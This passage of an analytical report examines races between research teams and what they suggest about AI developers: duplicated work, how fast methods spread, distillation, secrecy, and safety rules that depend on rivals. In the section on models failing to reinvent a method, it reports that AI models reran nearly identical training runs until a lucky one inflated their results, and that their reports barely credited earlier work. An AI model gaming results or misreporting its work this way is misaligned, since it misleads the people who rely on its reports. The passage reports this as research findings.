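The models of racing and parallel search rely largely on invented figures, but economists have measured some of the same effects in real research. The efforts to sequence the human genome and build the atomic bomb also provide evidence. None of these cases closely resembles the race to AGI, so how much we can learn from each depends on how it differs.

### Programmers competing on the same problem

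Online programming contests run by the company TopCoder gave economists something close to an experiment. TopCoder divided the entrants to each contest into groups of up to 20, called rooms. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems but competed mainly against the others in their room. Rooms varied in size, partly because some people registered and never turned up.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared contest rooms that worked on the same problem with different numbers of people, adjusting for skill. They used 9,661 results, each for one room working on one of 645 problems. Each extra rival lowered a room's average score by about five points, or a little under 2%. Boudreau and colleagues think people tried less hard because they were less likely to win. The best score in the room hardly changed, because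 each extra contestant also added a chance of an exceptional solution.

The balance depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field and had a standard method. In one, contestants had to calculate how many playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a certain length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields, and contestants had to work out their own approach. A question about basketball strategy needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

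| Effect of one more rival | Problems from one field | Problems combining several fields |
|---|---|---|
| On the average score | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| On the best score | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

The gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance, judging by the standard errors. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of problem.

Economists have since revised the theory that more rivals always mean less effort. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects mistakes in an influential 2008 model and shows that the most expert contestants may try harder when more people enter, because they must beat a better runner-up. Results from TopCoder's contests don't clearly support this. Scores near the top of the range fell the most, by about nine points for each extra rival, though Boudreau and colleagues warn that the scoring system may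 explain this.

The contests support the case for rivalry when nobody knows how to solve a problem, and the case against it when the method is well known. AGI research includes both kinds of work. Nobody knows whether present methods will lead to AGI, but training a somewhat larger model by a tested recipe is more like the card problem, where the method was well known.

We can infer little about AI from the size of these effects. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study can't show what a second or a fifth competitor adds. Losing contestants had also wasted only 75 minutes, whereas a losing AI developer could waste billions of dollars. And TopCoder was a single organiser that gave one problem to hundreds of people, so a pooled project could also hold contests among its own teams.

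Such a project might copy another of TopCoder's rules. After the programming ended, contestants could look for faults in the code of others in their room. They gained 50 points for finding a case where the code failed and lost 25 if they were wrong. Commercial rivals have the same reason to find each other's faults, but they don't always lose anything by making a false accusation.

### Rushing to publish protein structures

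A TopCoder contestant who made a careless mistake lost only their own points, but scientists who hurry can leave errors for other people to deal with.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, partly so that others can design drugs that bind to them. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Researchers can therefore use its records to see when two teams had been working on the same protein without knowing it. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) count a race whenever one team deposited its structure before another team's version became public.

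This measure misses teams that hurried because they feared a rival who never appeared. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated how attractive each protein had looked in advance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, based on facts such as the species it came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

They then compared attractive proteins, at the 90th percentile of this ranking, with unattractive ones at the 10th. About 10% of the attractive proteins ended up in a race, against 6% of the unattractive ones. Teams finished the attractive proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took almost two years. The structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which the database scores objectively, based mainly on how detailed the experimental data were and how well the proposed structure fitted them.

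Attractive proteins might simply be harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which governments funded to map a wide range of proteins. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less to gain from being first. The quality of their structures was also lower for attractive proteins, but the drop was much smaller. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. They estimate that competition made teams finish attractive proteins about four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a median structure down to roughly the 34th percentile.

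They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told that a rival was very likely working on the same project said they would finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. Biologists who expected a rival planned only slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, though people may not like to admit they would skip such checks.

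Haste then led to duplication. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals, and improved structures took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5bn and $8.8bn since 1971, compared with about $3bn for the Human Genome Project.

The low figure includes only the 18,963 repeats that met the strictest definition of an improvement, at $80,000 each. The high figure includes all 54,816 repeats at $160,000 each, even those that improved nothing, so it probably overstates the cost of racing.

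The scientists were also racing for a smaller prize than they thought. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 1,611 races and found that losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers, and losing teams were 2.6% less likely to publish at all. The structural biologists they surveyed expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. AI developers may be overestimating their prize too, as *Against racing to AGI* argues.

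Of the five cases, this one is the best evidence for critics of rivalry, because it links competition to both lower quality and repeated work. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in other fields if researchers agree about which projects are valuable, finishing second carries a large penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work. Safety testing at AI companies probably meets these conditions.

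The pressure to rush could be worse in AI. Biologists rushed even though a public database scored the quality of every protein structure. Nobody can score the safety of an AI model as objectively, so a developer could skip more safety work without anyone noticing. Publishing a poor protein structure is also fairly harmless, since it can stay in the database until somebody improves it.

### The public genome project and Celera

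Rushed work does less damage when later researchers can add to it instead of starting again. This was largely true of the human genome.

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced that the new company he headed, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in about three years. The public project divided the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then sequenced them one by one. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to put the fragments in order.

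Within months, the public project moved its deadline up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, a date it later moved up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan. Competition from Celera probably explains some of the speedup, but faster sequencing machines reached both sides at about the same time and would have shortened the work anyway.

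The public draft covered only about 90% of the genome and had many gaps, which the project spent the next three years filling. The draft was useful in the meantime, and little of the work on it was wasted.

The public project aimed to put new sequences online within a day, while Celera charged companies for access to its data and restricted what others could do with them. Celera's control over a gene's data lasted until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's ownership reduced later scientific research and product development on these genes by 20% to 30%. The effect persisted after the genes became public.

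Sequencing a gene for the second time was useful here, even though it repeated earlier work, because it made the gene free for everyone to study.

Williams compared what happened with what would have happened if Celera's genes had always been public. This comparison doesn't show whether science would have been better off without Celera. Suppose Celera made a gene available two years early, and research on it ran at 75% of its normal level from then on. The early start would add one and a half years' worth of research, which the later losses would cancel out after six more years. If Celera made the gene available only six months early, the losses would cancel out the gain after another year and a half. A race can therefore speed up a discovery and still reduce what people eventually do with it.

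Defenders of rivalry can point to the earlier timetable, and critics to the harm from private ownership. Both effects depended on a public competitor that had enough money to keep up with the company and published everything. AI has no such public project near the frontier. When a developer keeps a method private, outsiders have to wait for someone to leak, publish or rediscover it, and no one can predict how long that will take.

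### Several routes to the bomb

The genome race produced two methods because it had two sponsors. The Manhattan Project tried more methods than that under a single management.

A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium with a high proportion of uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Plutonium had to come from nuclear reactors that did not yet exist. In 1942 nobody knew which way of producing either material would work on a large scale, and the project's leaders feared that Germany was ahead, so they pursued several methods at once. They dropped the gas centrifuge later that year, but four other methods eventually contributed to the bombs.

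| Method | What it contributed | Approximate cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion | Raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to nearly 0.9% | $16m |
| Gaseous diffusion | Enriched the uranium further | $510m |
| Electromagnetic separation | Finished the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb | $480m |
| Nuclear reactors | Made the plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb | $390m |

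The three uranium methods started as alternatives, but none could produce enough bomb-grade uranium quickly on its own. In 1945 the engineers ran the plants in sequence, with each one feeding the next. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could order this, whereas three competing companies would have had to agree to trade partly enriched uranium and tell each other how their plants were performing.

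Even so, the project had neglected thermal diffusion, which the US Navy was developing separately. Groves built a plant only after Robert Oppenheimer, head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, learned of the Navy's progress in 1944 and recommended the method. A single organisation with an enormous budget had passed over a cheap and useful method, and was able to adopt it later because the Navy had kept working on it.

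A second line of research also rescued the plutonium bomb. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos realised that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simple design they had planned. They switched to implosion, a much harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943.

The Manhattan Project supports the claim that a pooled project can pursue several approaches in parallel. But it did so in wartime, when its leaders could spend about $2bn without defending each plant to a sceptical public. A peacetime AGI project would face more pressure to choose one approach early, as the US Air Force did with its aircraft. The physicists also had a clearer goal. They knew roughly what material they needed and how pure it had to be, whereas AI researchers don't agree on what would be enough for AGI.

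Pooling the work in one organisation, the Manhattan Project, did not stop the Americans from racing or taking dangerous shortcuts. Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944. The project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave because of that evidence. The reactor site at Hanford, in Washington State, processed used fuel after only a short cooling period to get plutonium sooner. This released radioactive iodine over nearby farms.

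### Opening Bell's patents

Groves could order one team to share its results with another. In 1956 the US government did something similar for the whole economy by settling a lawsuit.

The Bell System, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the equipment market. In the settlement, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

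*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from elsewhere. It found that free licensing caused a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 version of the study found a 17% increase in inventions building on Bell's patents, mainly from young and small companies.

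The difference probably arose because Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from itself. A newcomer could use Bell's telephone patents for free but would have struggled to find a customer, a problem that newcomers in other industries did not have.

This case supports the view that companies should share more of their research, and it suggests that sharing works best where newcomers can enter the market. AI might follow the same pattern. If the leading developers had to license their methods, small companies could build better products for medicine or engineering, but few could compete at the frontier because they would still lack the compute.

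The 1956 settlement made knowledge that was already public free to use, so it is a poor guide to a rule that would force AI developers to reveal secret methods. Bell had also already made the inventions it gave away, so the case can't show whether developers would do less research, as Gan's model predicts, if they had to share every future discovery.

### Uncertainty, openness and harm

The five cases differ in how much people knew about the right method, who could use the results, and who suffered when somebody hurried.

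| Case | Uncertainty about the method | Openness of results | Who bore the harm of haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Low or high, depending on the problem | Scores public after each contest | The contestant |
| Protein structures | High while growing crystals, lower afterwards | Secret until publication | Later researchers and drug designers |
| Human genome | Moderate, with two workable methods | One side published daily, the other charged for access | Researchers who had to use a rough draft |
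| Manhattan Project | High in 1942 | Secret, even between many of its own staff | Workers and people living nearby |
| Bell's patents | Low, as the inventions already existed | Published, but free to use only from 1956 | Nobody in particular, as there was no race |

Extra attempts were most useful when the method was uncertain, whether they came from rivals or from one organisation. To exploit this, Hill and Stein suggest that several teams could compete to grow crystals of a protein, the unpredictable part, and the first to succeed could then finish the structure without fear of being beaten. Structural biologists once had an informal rule like this, but it broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

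The equivalent in AI would be for many developers to explore new ideas but only one to carry out each very large training run. Developers would have to tell one another what they were working on, and the losers would have to let the winner sell the result. Biologists could not keep to such a rule even when only credit for a discovery was at stake, so AI companies would probably need a law or a contract to enforce it.

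Openness affected how long the damage from a race lasted. Biologists could correct a rushed structure because its author had to deposit it publicly. Celera lost its hold on a gene because a competitor published the same sequence. If AI developers hide both their methods and their failures, outsiders can neither correct rushed work nor end a developer's hold on a discovery by publishing it themselves.

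The evidence from these races is weakest on the risk of catastrophe. In most of them, haste led people to lose money, time or credit, and someone could correct the mistake later. Only the Manhattan Project endangered large numbers of outsiders, and it had no domestic competitor, so merging AI developers would not by itself make the new organisation careful with other people's lives.

The project is also the nearest precedent for research that might endanger everyone. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Using known physics, they calculated three years before the first test that this was extremely unlikely. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether an AGI would escape human control.

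## Do AI developers repeat each other's research, and how fast do findings spread?

Hill and Stein could count races between structural biologists because every team had to deposit its results, with a date, in one database. AI developers keep no such record, but outsiders can still look at how similar the developers' research is and how quickly one developer's findings reach the others. They need both kinds of evidence because companies can arrive at the same method by each paying to discover it or by copying whoever found it first, and only separate discovery wastes much money.

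### How much research could overlap

Most of the work that AI developers could duplicate is in experiments rather than final training runs. Denain and Wu's rough estimates are that final training runs account for about a tenth to a quarter of research compute spending at three companies.

Epoch AI began its estimate for OpenAI with documents that the company had shown investors in September 2024, which included a forecast for the rest of the year. They listed $3bn for training compute and $1bn for research compute, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the $1bn, which brought the total to $5bn. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. The largest produced GPT-4.5, and probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390m, the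 low ends $130m and the high ends $1.2bn. Even at $1.2bn, about three-quarters of the $5bn would have gone on other research.

That is the most that could overlap, since two developers could each spend nine-tenths of their research compute on experiments without running any of the same ones.

Frontier AI developers use similar basic methods. They all train transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then refine them with rewards. In an essay on AI software, Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not look very different as algorithms, although they came from different companies almost six years apart.

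Outsiders know much less about training data. The same essay argues that better data, including synthetic data, explains much of the recent progress, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on it. Developers publish little about how they choose and create this data, so the similarity outsiders can see is mostly in methods that were free to copy.

The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 suggest that the hidden research was similar too. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is partly a guess. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic had built a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic was either already working on something close to o1 or could work out the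 rest very quickly once it knew the idea worked.

### The same discovery twice

In July 2026, two teams of academics used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to solve the same open problem in quantum cryptography. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

The problem concerned unclonable encryption. This hides a message in quantum particles so that a thief cannot split it into two versions that two accomplices could both read after learning the key. If the message is a single bit, a 0 or a 1, the accomplices can always succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess. Cryptographers wanted a scheme that was quick to use, needed no unproven assumptions and kept the accomplices very close to one-half. Both teams found one. With n quantum bits, the chance that both accomplices read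 the message is at most

½ + ½√(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 quantum bits, that is about 50.05%.

In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls another team's scheme and proof "essentially identical" to his own. Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, let an AI model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. The other team, University of California professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, ran the same model inside software that helps models propose and criticise solutions.

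Chance played only a small part. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Another group had published a very similar scheme earlier in the year, but it had far fewer possible keys and no proof that it was secure enough.

The second proof was mostly duplication, but the teams had proved one step in different ways. They later merged their papers, and *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) gives both versions of that step. The teams lost little time to the duplication, because Ragavan's work took about two weeks and a mutual acquaintance noticed the overlap on the day both teams submitted. Two companies with secret projects would not have had a mutual acquaintance who was free to tell them about the overlap.

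Other teams were doing similar work at about the same time. Ananth and colleagues mention a third group that had independently studied a family of schemes that includes their own. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) lists two more papers from the same summer that prove versions of a related theorem, one by an efficient method and the other by an inefficient one.

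Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem, people now start by checking whether GPT can solve it. AI may therefore increase duplication on well-known questions, at least until researchers get used to checking who else has asked the same question. AI developers mostly use their own models for research, so the models they use vary a little more than those these cryptographers used.

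It is harder to say what happened in a dispute over gene-cutting enzymes. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported this in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific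 discovery on its own?*

Anthropic's search duplicated the Copenhagen research if the two teams worked independently, but it was a spillover if some of what the Copenhagen team knew reached the people guiding the search. The public evidence is not enough to tell which happened, and the same doubt applies whenever two AI developers release similar methods a few months apart.

### When models fail to reinvent a method

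An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that AI will not always lead different teams to the same result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to think of ideas, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

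Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain, but its method slowed training, and the figure was only 15% when compared over similar training times. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until a lucky one made their results look better.

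The cryptographers had asked for a proof of a specific statement, while Epoch AI asked for any method that worked well, which leaves many more ways to go wrong. Two developers that gave their agents a similarly open-ended problem might get quite different results, most of them poor. However, Epoch AI tested only one method, and both companies have since released better models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's small improvement in the experiment seems to have come from existing methods, and both models' reports barely acknowledged earlier work. A developer that relied on such reports could pay to duplicate old ideas, thinking they were new.

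Copying was also difficult. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Claude Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Rivals may therefore be unable to use a finding until some time after it becomes public, and they may have to repeat some of the experiments to make it work.

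### What 809 released models reveal

If good methods spread quickly, developers should get similar results from similar amounts of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, adjusted for lucky guesses. It estimated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the amount of text the model learned from.

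They then fitted this equation, in which y is a model's score as a fraction:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which accounts for gains getting smaller as scores approach 100%. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared by a certain date. The developer term captures how well a particular company's models do for their compute and date, and the remainder covers everything specific to one model.

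Shared improvements raised the left-hand side by 0.692 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. A developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)) to get the same rise from compute alone, so the whole field had in effect become about 7.5 times more efficient.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more. Scores rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The table breaks down that rise, though the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

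| Source of the improvement | Change in the logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Everything peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Across all 809 models in their study, it explains only 32%, and nearly half of the differences remain unexplained.

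The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. The data put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, about 5,000 times Llama 2's. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the number of chips and the length of the run imply only about 2 × 10²⁶, if the chips worked at 35% of their top speed. With that figure and no other change, extra compute would account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest part, and Mertens and colleagues also found that it dominated when they left out the least certain estimates. But the advantage of knowing better methods may be larger than their headline result indicates.

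The study also found large differences between companies. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so even a company with good methods can't be sure how efficient a model will be.

These advantages are evidence that some knowledge had not spread, but they do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had a secret. The equation implies that OpenAI's compute was about ten times as effective as a small developer's, but the margin of error runs from about a fifth as effective to more than 500 times as effective. Each company's estimate is also an average over the whole period, so it cannot show whether the company's advantage lasted or faded.

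Some of a company's apparent secrets may have come from someone else. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a stronger "teacher" model as part of a developer's own technology. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned partly from synthetic data. A company that trains on a rival's outputs could therefore look unusually inventive in these figures.

A study of released models also can't detect repeated research. If ten companies each spent $50m discovering the same improvement, the effect on their models would be the same as if one had discovered it and the others had read about it, and the equation would record shared progress either way. Failed experiments and abandoned models do not appear in the data. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, whose methods developers were rushing to rediscover at the time.

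### How long rivals take to catch up

In the mid-2020s, rivals usually matched a developer's new capability in less than a year. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that any frontier capability would probably be widely available in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer. Amodei's figures from November 2026 are similar, with the leading American developers rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models up to a year behind.

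These lags overstate how long knowledge takes to spread, because they include the rival's own training run. If the total lag is six months and the run takes three, the rival may have needed only three to learn the method and make it work. On the other hand, people usually count from a model's release. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its private lead longer than its public one.

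A rival can also understand a method but lack the chips to use it. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can make up for having ten times less compute, as was roughly the case for several Chinese companies. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A growing lag would therefore be weak evidence that American developers had become better at keeping secrets.

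### Papers, people and open models

Some of the most valuable findings spread because their discoverers published them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gained since the older networks of the 2010s to two changes, both published by Google researchers. One was the transformer. The other, known as Chinchilla after a Google DeepMind model, was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

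Companies with the most chips may gain most from published ideas. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. But the experiments were tiny compared with a frontier training run, so the pattern may not hold for much larger models.

Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from partial information. The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 knew its general design but not the details. Their system was about 80% accurate on one measure, compared with about 90% for the original. The academics spent months reconstructing details that Google DeepMind then published in full on the same day their own paper came out. But they also showed that a system trained with perhaps half the compute could come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, which nobody would have learned by waiting for DeepMind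 to publish.

The best-funded companies can more easily hire researchers who bring knowledge from elsewhere. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some people leave the richest developers for smaller ones, such as those who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but many more researchers move from universities to companies. Staff moves therefore spread findings but do not necessarily help weaker developers catch up.

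A new employee can also tell colleagues which approaches failed elsewhere, something papers seldom report. This probably makes hiring one of the better ways to avoid duplication, though employees may have a legal duty to keep such information confidential.

Anyone can download the weights of open models and study or adapt them. DeepSeek has also introduced methods that save compute, which rivals with far more chips can use too. But companies often change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, and Meta later moved towards keeping its best ones closed. Baidu moved towards openness after DeepSeek's success. A developer that relies on others' open models could lose this source of knowledge at short notice.

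### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation passes on a model's abilities without revealing how its developer built it. In the original technique, a small model learns from the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next word. A rival usually gets only the larger model's answers, which it can collect as a paying customer.

DeepSeek showed how effective distillation can be by using about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of questions that the models answered correctly on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

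| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest distilled version | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium distilled version | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest distilled version | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium version scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but about a third lower on the other two tests. A distilled model can therefore seem to have caught up if people look only at its best result.

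The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting could have provided about 100 billion. It guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs to a fraction, though probably not to as little as a tenth. The follower still has to build its own systems for learning by trial and error, so it may repeat much of the leader's engineering.

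The US government has treated distillation as a matter of national security. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in July as a standard technique. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models to build competing ones.

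Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Their view fits Epoch AI's estimate better.

Outsiders who can examine only the finished model find it hard to prove that it was distilled from another. Some compare the words that models overuse, and these comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Z.ai's GLM-5 has often identified itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because the model may have picked up the name from AI-written text on the web.

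### What secrecy costs and what it protects

Suppose a company spends $100m to find a new training method, including $80m on approaches that fail. If it publishes everything, four rivals can each adopt the method for $20m, and the five companies spend $180m in total. If the rivals learn nothing and each find the method from scratch, the total is $500m. If they hear that the method exists and roughly how it works, they might each avoid half of the $80m in failed work and spend $60m, for a total of $340m.

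The third case is probably closest to what happened after o1. Secrecy in that case adds $160m to the industry's costs, but the discoverer pays $100m whether or not it keeps its finding secret. It has no reason to consider its rivals' extra spending, and secrecy gives it some months as the only seller of the better model. Income from those months also helps pay for the research, which quick imitation would discourage, as Schumpeter warned.

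Secrecy can also keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Methods that save compute add to this danger even if they don't advance the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest score on their test fell 50-fold among the main developers in about two years. If the compute needed to train a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon fell as much, far more people could afford to train one.

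Secrecy may also add some variety to research, which makes extra attempts at a problem more worthwhile, but leaks are frequent enough to weaken this benefit. Leaks are also too slow and incomplete to remove the reason to race, which immediate publication of everything would do in Gan's model.

Safety research is easy to share because it reveals little that is dangerous, but it is harder to decide whether to share failed capability experiments. Repeating them probably accounts for much of the duplicated spending, but publishing them would also help rivals find working methods sooner.

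### What it would take to measure the waste

Denain and Wu estimated how companies divide their research spending, and Mertens and colleagues estimated how much capability companies get from their compute, but neither group estimated how much research is duplicated. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5bn in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. The published figures are consistent with a tenth of that spending ($450m) having repeated rivals' work, or half of it ($2.25bn).

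A proper estimate of how much research AI developers duplicate would need internal records from at least two of them. For each project, the records would have to include the research question, start and end dates, cost, findings, and what the researchers already knew of others' results. An auditor could then match projects between companies, exclude those that served as useful checks or tried a different approach, and add up the cost of the rest.

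Judging whether two experiments duplicate each other would take expertise. An idea that fails in a small model may work in a large one, and a result from DeepSeek's network may not hold for OpenAI's, so researchers can learn different things from two experiments with the same title. Nearly identical experiments can also have different titles.

Developers would not give each other such records, but they could deposit dated descriptions with an independent body to keep sealed, as the Protein Data Bank does with new structures before publication. Embedded evaluators could check that the descriptions were accurate. Descriptions of a few hundred projects from two companies would be enough for a first estimate, and they could be opened after a year or two, when most of the details had lost their commercial value.

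## Do AI developers cut corners when rivals press?

Developers publish more about safety than about their failed experiments, so outsiders have more evidence about caution than about duplication. The best evidence about caution is companies' written statements of how they will respond to rivals. Reports of rushed testing describe more directly the behaviour people worry about, but they usually don't show why the testing was rushed. A company that tests too little may be afraid of a competitor, or it may be saving money, overconfident or badly run.

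### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

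A reasonable case for this provision is that OpenAI's model protects few people by refusing to help a terrorist if a rival's equally capable model will help. The case is weaker if the rival's model is less capable or harder to access.

This argument also gets weaker as more developers rely on it. Suppose one careless developer's model creates a 10% chance of severe harm, and each of four other developers would add half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 12%. OpenAI's provision sets no numerical threshold for a "meaningful" increase.

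Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers decide whether a release's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not attach the same conditions to that judgement.

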